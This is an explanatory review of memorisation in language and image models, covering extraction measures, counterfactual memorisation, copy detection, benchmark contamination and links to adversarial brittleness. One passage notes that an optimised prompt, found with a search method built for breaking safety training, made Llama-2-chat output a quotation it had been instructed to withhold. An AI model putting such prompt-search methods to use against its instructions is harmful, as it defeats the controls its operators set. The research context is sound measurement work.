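# Memorisation in generative models and its effects on robustness, interpretability and reliability

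## What is memorisation in a generative model, and why might it do more than leak data?

A generative model, such as a chatbot or image generator, is a computer program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the data it learned from. Memorisation happens when the model stores information specific to particular training examples, beyond the general patterns they share with others. People mostly discover it through recitation, when the model outputs an exact or near-exact copy of a training passage or image. Getting a model to recite is called extraction, and the usual method is to supply the start of a training passage and check whether the model's continuation matches the original.

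A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This mostly favours general patterns, such as grammar, common facts and the usual structure of a recipe. But the procedure doesn't distinguish between learning a pattern and storing a particular passage. If a passage appears often enough in the training data, or is so unusual that no pattern predicts it, storing it is the surest way to reduce the model's error on it. A user who types the opening words may then get the rest.

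A diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, is trained on images with varying amounts of random noise added, and learns to estimate the clean image underneath. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. When many similar training images could lie under the same noise, the best estimate is a blend of them, and the result is a new image. When only one fits, for example because hundreds of copies of it carry the same caption, the best estimate is that image, and every step moves the output closer to it. With a finite training set, a network that reached the exact minimum of its training error would output only training images. Diffusion models produce new images because real networks fall short of that minimum.

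### Storage, knowledge and overfitting

A language model might produce a paragraph from an obscure blog word for word, the statement that Canberra is the capital of Australia, or the value of 2 to the power 100.

The blog paragraph is a clear case of memorisation, because a model that had never trained on the blog could not have produced it. The fact about Canberra must also be stored in the weights, since no rule derives it. But thousands of documents contain that fact, and leaving out any one of them would change nothing, so it counts as knowledge that many examples share. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats a city's zip code the same way, and contrasts it with a private phone number that occurs in very few training examples.

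*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives an arithmetic example. If a training document asks for 2 to the power 100 and gives the 31-digit answer, a model that later outputs those digits may have stored them, or it may have learned to multiply. A match with the training data therefore does not prove memorisation by itself. A cleaner test compares models that trained on the example with models that did not. The difference in their performance on it is called the example's counterfactual memorisation.

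In *SoK*, a survey of memorisation in machine learning, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) call the distinction between storing data and learning patterns somewhat artificial. For example, if only one training document mentions the capital of a tiny island, a model that learns the capital has both memorised an example and gained useful knowledge.

Memorisation differs from overfitting because it concerns single examples. A model overfits when, averaged over the whole dataset, it does well on its training data and markedly worse on new data. Usynin and colleagues note that memorisation usually sets in before overfitting does. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how defences in machine learning interact with one another's risks, point out that generative models overfit little but still copy whole training records. A developer who checks only the gap between training and test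 error will therefore miss this copying.

The established concerns about memorisation are privacy, copyright and fairness. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) links memorisation to leaks of private information and disputes over intellectual property. The early language model GPT-2, for example, could reproduce personal contact details and copyrighted text (*Beyond Disclosure*, 2026). Models that disproportionately retain patterns from over-represented groups may also amplify bias (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*).

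### Robustness, interpretability and reliability

Whether memorisation does wider damage depends on three properties, each of which needs a definition that someone could measure.

Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs are reworded, perturbed, altered by an attacker or drawn from a different source. Test data that differ systematically from the training data are called out-of-distribution data. A tester can measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on versions that are paraphrased or have different names and numbers.

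Interpretability is the extent to which people can explain correctly and compactly how a model produces its outputs. An explanation is correct to the extent that it predicts what happens when a researcher switches off or alters the components it includes. It is more compact when it includes fewer components.

A model is reliable if, in actual use, it is consistently correct and its confidence matches its accuracy, which is called calibration. Reliability includes accuracy on new questions and agreement between repeated answers to the same question. For a calibrated model, about 80 per cent of the answers to which it assigns 80 per cent probability should be right. A model can be robust without being reliable if it gets paraphrased questions wrong just as often as the originals.

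### Four routes to wider harm

**Memorisation might use up capacity.** A model has a fixed number of parameters, or weights, and capacity used to store passages may be unavailable for learning patterns. Morris and colleagues measured this capacity by training GPT-type models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so anything the model retains is memorised. They found a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 in a different set-up, though storage there also grew roughly in line with model size. At the higher figure, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes, far less than the roughly 7 terabytes of training text that Morris and colleagues cite for a model of that size.

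However, their results on real text are evidence against the simple version of this worry. The models memorised details of specific passages until they reached capacity. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, they memorised fewer of these details on average and learned general patterns instead. This average doesn't show whether the models still memorise heavily repeated passages.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) argues that memorisation can stop a model from learning a better rule by bringing its training error to zero. Suppose most photographs of cows in a dataset show grass. A network can learn to identify cows by the grass and memorise the few cows on beaches as exceptions. It then makes no training errors that would push it to learn what cows look like. This harm requires both the misleading shortcut and the memorised exceptions. The paper considers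 memorisation benign when the model has learned the true rule and memorises only the remaining noise.

**Familiar wording might trigger a stored answer.** If someone changes one number in a well-known puzzle, the model may return the answer to the original. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, cite earlier work in which models seem to generalise on familiar surface forms but fail on altered versions. Researchers disagree about whether memorisation also makes models more vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Li and colleagues hold that models which rely on memorised features tend to be fragile under adversarial perturbations, small changes that an attacker designs to cause errors. Wei and colleagues consider the risk of such attacks not obviously related to memorisation.

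**Recitation might rely on narrow internal machinery.** If each stored passage depends on a few components of its own, an account of how the model handles ordinary text will not cover it, and a full description will need a general mechanism plus a very long list of special cases. But a small, separate mechanism may be easier to find and describe than a diffuse one. Li and colleagues, in the same survey where they blame memorisation for fragility, say it also helps explanation, because people can use the training instances a network has encoded to trace its decisions. Memorisation could help in this way and still make the model's mechanism harder to describe, because finding the training example behind an output helps a user who wants to know where an answer came from, but is far from a full account of how the model computed it.

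**Memorisation might make test scores misleading.** Benchmarks are public, and their questions or answers can end up in the training data, a problem known as contamination. The model then scores well by recall, and its score overstates how well it will do on new questions. Contamination need not make the model itself worse, but it harms people who decide to rely on the model because of its score.

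### The argument that good learners must memorise

All four routes treat memorisation as a defect, but Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the best possible learner has to memorise for many natural datasets. He starts from the observations that real data have a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and a great many rare ones, and that a learner often cannot predict a rare kind well until it has seen at least one example of it.

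In an invented example, a programmer trains a classifier on 1,000 photographs of birds, 100 of which are each the only one of their kind because of an unusual species, a strange angle or a wrong label. Fifty of these come from kinds that will each make up 0.1 per cent of future photographs, and the other 50 come from kinds that will practically never recur. The classifier cannot tell from a single photograph which kinds will recur. If it memorises all 100 labels, it gets the recurring kinds right, and they make up 50 × 0.1 = 5 per cent of future photographs. It also stores 50 useless labels, but these do not reduce its accuracy because their kinds practically never recur. A classifier that ignores one-offs loses 5 percentage points of accuracy if it gets the recurring kinds wrong without memorising them.

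Feldman's theorem puts this in general form. In the special case that counts only one-off examples:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the learner does not fit)

Here τ₁ is the average share of future data that a kind makes up, given that it appeared exactly once among the n training examples. In the bird example it is 0.5/n. Feldman calculates a value of about 0.47/n for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds under Zipf's law, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. Around 17 per cent of those examples are one-offs, and multiplying τ₁ by their number gives a loss of about 8 percentage points of accuracy. With ten equally common classes, a model that hasn't memorised the one-offs can still guess their labels correctly a tenth of the time, which reduces the loss to about 7 points, the figure Feldman reports.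 Since the lowest achievable error in this setting is about 15 per cent, not memorising raises the error by nearly half. If hardly any kinds have frequencies near 1/n, τ₁ becomes negligible and the argument no longer holds.

The theorem concerns the labels that a classifier assigns. It does not imply that a language model must store a paragraph verbatim, though theorists have since derived a related error bound for rare facts. The basic version of Feldman's theorem treats each kind of example as an isolated point. To extend the result to realistic data, he assumes that labelling one member of a kind correctly helps with the others, which he shows for some linear classifiers and considers likely for deep networks. He does not defend all memorisation, because storing a wrong label can do harm when the kind has plenty of other, correctly labelled examples.

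Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the data. For each training image, they then compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, training on an image raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points for about 32 per cent of the training set. Removing all of these memorised images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6, so the memorised images contributed somewhat more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones.

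Feldman and Zhang ran a sharper test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They identified the memorised training images that each had a large effect on a particular test image, and retrained without them. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. On the 888 test images linked to the removed ones, it fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. This matches the theory's prediction that memorising an unusual example helps a model with the few similar ones and hardly anything else.

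Some of the apparent benefit of memorisation, though, comes from test material leaking into the training set. CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates and photographs from the same series, and the strongest links almost always joined such images. More than 80 per cent of the links were weaker and joined images that looked alike but mostly came from different series.

Feldman and Zhang kept a trained network's internal representation fixed and retrained only the last layer on random subsets of the data. By their measure, 38 training images then counted as memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. These classifiers therefore don't store unusual examples in a separate lookup table at the output.

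The long-tail argument also complicates the fairness worry, because rare kinds of example often come from under-represented groups. A technique that suppresses all memorisation will therefore reduce accuracy most for those groups. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should separate atypical but valid examples, which improve fairness and generalisation when memorised, from noise, which endangers robustness and privacy. But Feldman points out that when an example appears only once, a learner often cannot tell from the data alone which kind it is.

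### The common-cause problem

If a study finds that models which recite more training data also fail more often on reworded questions, that doesn't show that memorisation caused the failures. *Beyond Disclosure* lists duplicated examples and larger model capacity among the things that raise measured memorisation, and longer training raises it too. Each of these also changes a model's behaviour independently of memorisation. For example, training for ten passes over a small dataset will leave more of it in the weights, but will also shift the model's style and its confidence on everything else. Model size can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A larger model recites more and usually copes better with rewording, so a naive comparison across sizes could make memorisation appear to improve robustness.

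Zhang and Emami point out that when two models differ in how much they memorise, it is hard to tell whether memorisation causes the other differences between them. They therefore train families of models with the same architecture, data and optimisation settings, and vary only the memorisation pressure, meaning how strongly the training method pushes a model to reproduce its training examples. This rules out size, repetition and training length as explanations. It does not fully isolate memorisation, because the method encourages more confident predictions on the training text, and measures of reliability take confidence into account. Zhang and Emami report that calibration did not get worse, which reduces this problem in their experiments, though the design still allows it.

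## How is memorisation measured?

Researchers measure memorisation in several ways. Some measures count what a model outputs and others estimate what it stores, so they can give different results. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences, and notes that these are averages for particular models and datasets under a particular procedure. The choice of measure can determine the result of a study of memorisation's side effects.

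### Extraction

Researchers give the model an opening, called the prefix, and check whether it reproduces the text that follows, called the suffix. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens and required the next 50 tokens to match. They found that models reproduced more text when the prefix was longer, and that model size and duplication also had an effect.

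The tester needs to know, or guess, what was in the training data. The test also usually has the model generate greedily, always choosing the most probable next token, so one wrong token can make the test miss a memorised passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. Its greedy continuation matched the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix. The correct 37th token was the model's second choice, so the output diverged from the suffix and the test recorded a failure. But many deployed chatbots pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. When Pythia did so, choosing among its 40 most probable tokens each time, it had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the whole suffix.

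Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no result with a probability, p, that a single sample recites the suffix. Computing it takes one pass through the model, because p is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each correct token in turn. All of n independent samples fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

chance of at least one recitation in n samples = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

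If the probability p of generating a passage in one sample is 0.01, a user who samples 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, of seeing it. Reaching 95 per cent takes 299 samples. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that produce text by removing noise over several steps and calculates p from the probability of recovering each token at its own step.

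The two measures can give very different rates. On 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, which were in Pythia's training data, Hayes and colleagues extracted 1.3 per cent from Pythia 2.8B with greedy decoding, and up to 9.04 per cent when they allowed enough samples. The choice of measure can also change which model appears to memorise more. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same collection of text, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate on the probabilistic measure for any number of samples. Researchers testing whether the model that memorises more is also more brittle would therefore get opposite answers from the two measures.

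### Ruling out predictable text

A model may also reproduce a passage it never trained on, especially if the passage is short or formulaic. Hayes and colleagues checked for this with unseen emails from a dataset for detecting spam. They counted an email as reproduced if the model had at least a 10 per cent chance of reciting it once or more in a very large number of samples. Fewer than 1 per cent of the unseen emails met this threshold, compared with over 5 per cent of the training emails. But the unseen emails may have been harder or easier to predict than the training emails, which were office correspondence.

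A fairer check uses unseen text that closely resembles the training text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training set, with 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages. They put the rate for unseen passages at 1.84 per cent, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74 per cent for training passages and at most 0.04 per cent for unseen ones, and the one match from the unseen set was text the model had probably trained on.

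Counting short matches can greatly exaggerate memorisation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study of fine-tuned models and books, reports a coverage figure for 243 pairs of book and model. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) objects that this figure exaggerates memorisation because it includes matches far shorter than the field accepts as evidence.

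Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. Suppose a researcher has 999 unseen passages and will accept a 1 per cent rate of false alarms. She computes p for each of them, then counts a suspected training passage as memorised only if its p is above the tenth-highest of these values. An unseen passage of the same kind would pass at most 1 per cent of the time. This guarantee depends on how well the unseen passages match the suspected ones. It also covers only false alarms, so a passage that fails the test may still be memorised.

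The test can detect memorised text that the model is very unlikely to output verbatim. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data with newer books by the same authors. They found evidence of memorisation for 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent was likely to come out verbatim within 100,000 samples. At the threshold for this comparison, the probability p of generating a passage verbatim in one sample was about 10⁻²¹. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing such a passage, someone drawing a thousand samples a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe. Measuring what can be extracted in a realistic number of attempts is therefore useful for studying leaks, but it gives a poor estimate of how much memorised text could be affecting the model's other behaviour.

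### Counterfactual memorisation

Counterfactual memorisation avoids the need for matched passages. For a training example x:

mem(x) = mean performance on x of models trained with x − mean performance on x of models trained without x

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, estimated this for three text datasets. For each dataset they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. They measured performance as the share of tokens for which the model's first choice was correct, given the real text before it.

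In an invented example, models trained with a local news report predict 85 per cent of its tokens correctly, and models trained without it predict 40 per cent. The report's score is the difference, 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. For a stock market notice that resembles thousands of others, the figures might be 90 per cent and 87 per cent, giving a score of 0.03. The real scores followed this pattern, with 0.65 for a news item in capital letters, 0.28 for a report about a suspended school student and 0.04 for a template notice about share options. Some very irregular documents also had low scores, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly.

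Counterfactual memorisation misses text that is repeated many times in the training data. If the data contains 500 copies of a passage, removing one changes almost nothing, so the score is near zero even if the model reproduces the passage perfectly. Repetition therefore lowers the score, even though it raises extraction. This makes sense if the aim is to find information that came from a single document. But a researcher who suspects that a much-copied puzzle is causing errors would have to remove all its copies together to detect their effect.

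The main obstacle is that nobody can afford to train a large commercial model hundreds of times. Influence functions are a shortcut that uses a single trained model to estimate how its errors would change if an example were missing from its training data. Usynin and colleagues report that these estimates agree poorly with actual retraining, apparently even more poorly in larger and deeper networks, and they recommend retraining where it is affordable. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes another single-model measure, which divides the probability of a suffix given its own prefix by an estimate of the suffix's prior probability. However, this ratio could also be high without memorisation if the suffix follows from its prefix by arithmetic.

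### Compression and capacity

Another approach treats a model as a compressed file. If a short prompt produces a long passage, the rest of the passage must have come from the weights. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define:

adversarial compression ratio = tokens in the passage ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

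Schwarzschild and colleagues divide the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that elicits it, and count the text as memorised if the ratio is above 1. For example, a 24-token quotation whose shortest prompt is 6 tokens has a ratio of 4. To find the shortest prompt, they start with five random tokens and adjust them with a search method that other researchers developed for breaking models' safety training. If the search succeeds, they try again with one token fewer, and if it fails, they add five. The search can miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio may be too low.

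This method can find memorised text that a developer has tried to hide. Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotations, and it refused an ordinary request for one. An optimised prompt still elicited the quotation despite the instruction. Someone relying on ordinary extraction would have wrongly concluded that the model had not memorised it.

But an optimised prompt can also make a model produce text that was not in its training data. Cooper and colleagues used the method to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and then a statement of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Schwarzschild and colleagues had found low ratios for text posted after training, so the measure may still separate training text from other text on average. A ratio above 1 for one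 passage is weak evidence of memorisation without a matched comparison. The ratio is also misleading when a short instruction has a long answer, such as a request to count from 1 to 1,000. Schwarzschild and colleagues treat this case as a grey area outside their purpose.

Morris and colleagues, whose ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter came from random data, apply compression to a whole dataset. A model that assigns probability P to a sequence can encode it in −log₂ P bits. Suppose a sequence has ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,024. Without a model, it takes 10 × 10 = 100 bits to write down. If a trained model gives it a probability of 2⁻³⁰, 30 bits are enough, and the other 70 must be in the weights. Adding up these savings over the dataset and dividing by the number of parameters gives the bits stored per parameter.

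With ordinary text, some of the savings come from knowing the language, and researchers have to estimate that part and subtract it. Morris and colleagues call the remainder unintended memorisation. It includes details the model stored but would never recite, which extraction misses. However, a total for the dataset doesn't show which passages the model stored, so researchers cannot use it to compare memorised and unmemorised questions within the same model.

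### Copied images

The usual check for image models is to generate some pictures and find the nearest neighbour of each in the training set. The result depends on the distance measure. If it compares corresponding pixels, shifting a copied photograph by a few pixels can be enough to hide the match. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (van den Burg and Williams, 2021) adds that a small sample of original-looking pictures doesn't rule out memorisation, because the sample may have missed the copies.

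They propose a score based on the probability density that a model assigns to a training image x:

score(x) = log P(x | all the data) − log P(x | all the data except x)

This is counterfactual memorisation with log probability as the measure of performance. Retraining once for every image would be impractical, so they split the data into ten parts, left out one part at a time and repeated the procedure ten times with new splits. They tested it on variational autoencoders, which compress images into short codes and learn to generate images from such codes. For one handwritten digit, the log probability rose from about −178 without the image to −97 with it, a score of about 81. The second value was typical for images of that digit, so the model gave the image a typical log probability only because it had trained on it. There was no gap between training and test error, so the model had memorised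 the image without overfitting.

Van den Burg and Williams found no strong correlation between their memorisation score and a nearest-neighbour measure. Their score measures how much the probability a model assigns to an image depends on having that image in the training data, while the nearest-neighbour measure is based on how close the model's samples are to the image. The score works only for models that provide a probability density, and its values may not be comparable between datasets.

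Other tests look for copying in the generated images. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a 2020 test by Meehan and colleagues that compares training images, generated images and unused real images. The test indicates copying if the generated images are, on average, much closer to the training set than the unused real ones are. Because the test relies on an average, samples far from the training data can hide copied ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a generator that output an exact training example 40 per cent of the time and poor, scattered samples otherwise. The test found no copying because the scattered samples were so far from the training data.

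Their own definition looks at the neighbourhood of each training example. A generated example counts as a copy if it falls in a region around a training example that satisfies two conditions:

share of generated data in the region ≥ λ × share of real data in the region

share of real data in the region ≤ γ

The user chooses λ, which sets how over-represented the region must be, and γ, which keeps the region small. With λ = 20 and γ = 0.01, a region that contains 0.1 per cent of real images and 5 per cent of generated ones qualifies, because the generator over-represents it by a factor of 50. The copy rate is the share of all generated examples that fall in such regions, and for the constructed generator it is 40 per cent. Small regions contain too few real examples to count, so the method extrapolates from larger ones and needs the data to be fairly smooth. The method also still depends on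 distance, so a generator that applied a colour filter to its training photographs would not be flagged for copying, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge.

### The perturbation sensitivity hypothesis

Developers of code-generating models often keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot be sure which test problems a model has seen. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) try to get around this with the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis, which is that performance collapses after a small change to the input if the model has memorised the material, but declines gradually if the model has learned general rules for handling it. They illustrate this with GPT-4o. As they altered the text, its completion of a Shakespeare poem deteriorated abruptly, while its completion of a recent BBC text deteriorated slowly.

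They tested eight code models on 19 benchmarks. For problems in English they had another model paraphrase the instructions with increasing distance from the original, and for problems in code they renamed more and more variables. At each level of change they averaged the model's performance over several answers, and then calculated:

sensitivity = largest fall in performance between one level of change and the next

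If performance at successive levels is 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.41 and 0.40, the sensitivity is 0.86 − 0.41 = 0.45. Most models had a sensitivity below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks, but StarCoder reached about 0.8 on the APPS benchmark, a result Djiré and colleagues interpret as possible memorisation. Sensitivity was low on two benchmarks that many researchers suspect of having leaked into training data. It was between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java programs, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security fixes. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that models may have learned general patterns from these benchmarks.

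Djiré and colleagues list APPS among StarCoder's training data, which gives the StarCoder result some independent support. But they also list CodeContest, another of their benchmarks, and the sensitivity on APPS stood out from that on all the others. Either StarCoder did not memorise CodeContest, or it did and the measure failed to detect it.

Djiré and colleagues admit that high sensitivity can also come from a gap in the model's knowledge. A model that has never seen a problem may rely on variable names as clues and fail when they change. They also suggest that a model trained on very many copies of a problem might learn to tolerate small changes to it without learning anything more general, and think this may explain the low sensitivity on Defects4J and CVEFixes. The score can therefore be high without memorisation or low despite it.

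These errors matter to anyone ranking benchmarks by contamination. But even if the measure classified every problem correctly, it could not be used to test whether memorisation causes brittleness. Suppose a researcher labels as memorised every problem on which accuracy falls sharply after rewording, and then reports that models are less robust on memorised problems. That result is guaranteed, because she chose the problems for their lack of robustness. To test the hypothesis, she would have to establish what the model had memorised by some other means before changing the wording.

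### Which measures can show side effects

A measure of memorisation is safe to use if its calculation does not build in a link to the outcome being studied, so the choice of measure depends on the outcome. Extraction with matched controls and counterfactual memorisation both suit studies of robustness to rewording, because they use only the original wording. The adversarial compression ratio is a bad choice for studying attacks, because it already measures how easily an optimised prompt can steer the model.

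Calibration requires more care, because a change in training that makes a model more confident about everything raises the probabilities used in probabilistic extraction and also alters calibration, even if the model has stored nothing new. Matched controls reduce this problem, because the extra confidence also raises the threshold. Zhang and colleagues' version of counterfactual memorisation largely avoids it, because it measures only whether the model's most probable token is correct.

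Another overlap occurs in studies of contaminated benchmarks. If x is a test question and performance means answering it correctly, then mem(x) is the amount by which training on x improved the score. This is a good measure of the inflation, but it isn't separate evidence of what caused it. To test whether stored wording inflates scores, a researcher could measure storage by extracting the question's text, and inflation by comparing scores on old and new questions.

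Counterfactual memorisation is the better choice when models are small enough to retrain, because the experimenter decides which examples each model sees. For large models, extraction with matched controls is more practical. It can work even when the developer hasn't disclosed the training data, as long as the researcher can estimate the probabilities and find similar text published after training ended. But the model may have memorised some passages too weakly for the test to detect. A study that treats all passages that fail the test as unmemorised will probably underestimate whatever effect memorisation has.

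## Does memorising more make a model brittle?

Researchers first linked memorisation to brittleness in classifiers (models that assign a label to each input) that had memorised wrong labels. Large neural networks can fit a training set perfectly even when some of its labels are wrong, and still label new data accurately, which theorists call benign overfitting. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) argued that this overfitting is no longer benign when someone attacks the model.

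### Wrong labels in classifiers

Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a cat with the label "dog". A network that fits this label outputs "dog" for that exact photograph, and usually for very similar images too. This region of error is tiny, so ordinary photographs hardly ever fall into it and test accuracy stays high. But an attacker can search for it, and if a correctly classified photograph of a cat lies nearby, a change too small for a person to notice may move it into the region.

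Sanyal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker can reach such a region from almost anywhere in the data. Much of the data must lie in k small balls of radius ρ, each containing inputs of only one true class. Together the balls hold a share c₁ of the data, and each holds a share of at least c₂/k. Each training label is wrong with probability η. Any classifier that fits all the labels is then vulnerable on at least a share c₁ of new data, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

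number of training examples ≥ (k / ηc₂) × ln(k / δ)

An input is vulnerable here if an attacker can cause an error by moving it at most 2ρ. With this many examples, every ball probably contains a mislabelled one, and any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart.

For example, if 100 balls each hold 1 per cent of the data and 5 per cent of labels are wrong, about 18,400 training examples make all the data vulnerable with 99 per cent probability. Each ball then receives about 184 examples, of which about 9 have the wrong label, so every ball very likely has at least one.

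Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 noisy copies of two handwritten digits, flipped some labels and trained a network until it fitted them all. In one version, over a range of noise rates, error on new images stayed close to zero while error under attack rose sharply. Most successful attacks moved an image close to a mislabelled training image. Attacks succeeded less often earlier in training, when the network had learned to tell the digits apart but had not yet fitted the wrong labels.

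Wrong labels are only part of the cause, because networks trained on clean labels are vulnerable too. Adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training set, makes a network more robust, and Sanyal and colleagues found that it also keeps the network from fitting some wrong labels. After they gave random labels to 15 per cent of the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But at least 7,500 images had random labels, so the network still fitted most of those labels.

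Adversarial training also failed to fit unusual but correctly labelled images, the kind that Feldman argued a good classifier has to memorise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, test accuracy fell from 95.25 per cent with ordinary training to 92.77 per cent with weak adversarial training and 81.62 per cent with a stronger version. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of this loss to the failure to fit these rare images. In their experiments, not memorising contributed to robustness but reduced accuracy on unusual inputs.

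The theorem's conditions are strict, and real data may not fall into balls that each contain a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed this condition. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover all the inputs that can occur. An attacker who can move inputs by ρ then succeeds on at least a quarter of new data, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

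number of training examples ≥ (8N / η) × ln(2N / δ)

This law is very general, but N can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. For MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the guarantee would need at least 10⁷⁸⁴ examples, yet networks trained on 50,000 images with label noise are already vulnerable. A better proof of the same generality could not close this gap, because they also describe data for which a classifier can fit an enormous number of noisy labels and stay robust. The vulnerability of real networks must therefore depend on how they classify inputs that lie between training examples, which the law does not specify.

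The kind of label error matters as well. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 using human annotators' labels, about 9 per cent of which were wrong. A network that fitted these labels was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels, while random errors at the same rate clearly reduced robustness. The images that people mislabelled had high memorisation scores, a sign that they were unusual. An unusual image has few neighbours, so an attacker has few starting points near it.

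These results do not apply directly to a language model that copies correct text. The attacker exploits a wrong answer that the model has fitted, and moving an input towards a correct stored answer causes no error. The theorems also assume that each input has one true label and that an attacker can change it by tiny amounts, whereas a prompt can have many acceptable continuations and changes by whole tokens. The closest parallels in text are a false statement that the model has memorised and a correct answer that it recites after someone has changed the question. A faithfully copied poem is neither of these, so the claim that copying makes a language model brittle needs separate evidence.

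### Over-memorisation in fine-tuning

The most direct evidence comes from Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open language model, by training it further on 100,000 mathematics questions with worked solutions from the MetaMathQA dataset. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole model, and compared the model after 3 epochs (passes through the training data) with the same model after 10.

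The two versions did almost equally well on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, with 75.6 per cent correct at epoch 3 and 76.4 per cent at epoch 10. But their perplexity on the test solutions was very different. For a solution y to a question x,

perplexity = exp(−(1 / number of tokens in y) × ln P(y | x))

A perplexity of 16 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the solution's tokens is 1 in 16. The epoch 10 model's perplexity on GSM8K's reference solutions was about 4.5 times that of the epoch 3 model. It still reached the right answers, but gave much lower probabilities to correct solutions written by other people. Ruan and colleagues call this state over-memorisation. Unlike ordinary overfitting, it does not reduce accuracy on similar test questions.

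They also checked how easily someone could tell training examples from unseen ones. Given one random example of each, a simple test based on the model's error picked out the training example 58.5 per cent of the time at epoch 3 and 72.2 per cent at epoch 10, so the later model had stored more about its particular training examples.

Perplexity also rose while accuracy held steady in two other models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and with several fine-tuning methods. The same pattern appeared in code generation, where perplexity rose from 1.66 to 4.08 over ten epochs while the success rate went from 37.8 to 50.6 per cent. Ruan and colleagues count GPQA, a science test, as another case, but that result means little because the model's accuracy levelled off at around 25 per cent, which is what guessing would give on four-option questions.

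To test robustness, they added harmless preambles to the prompts, such as a sentence proposing to work through the problem together. With the preambles, average accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 1.5 points to 74.1 per cent for the epoch 3 model, and by about 4 points to 72.4 per cent for the epoch 10 model. They also tested both models on six other mathematics and science benchmarks, which they treat as out-of-distribution, and tried two repairs.

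| Benchmark (accuracy, %) | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 | Merged | Reweighted, epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 76.4 | 78.5 | 76.4 |
| MATH | 28.9 | 28.5 | 31.4 | 29.6 |
| SVAMP | 77.1 | 75.3 | 77.8 | 74.5 |
| ASDiv | 81.7 | 79.1 | 81.5 | 80.8 |
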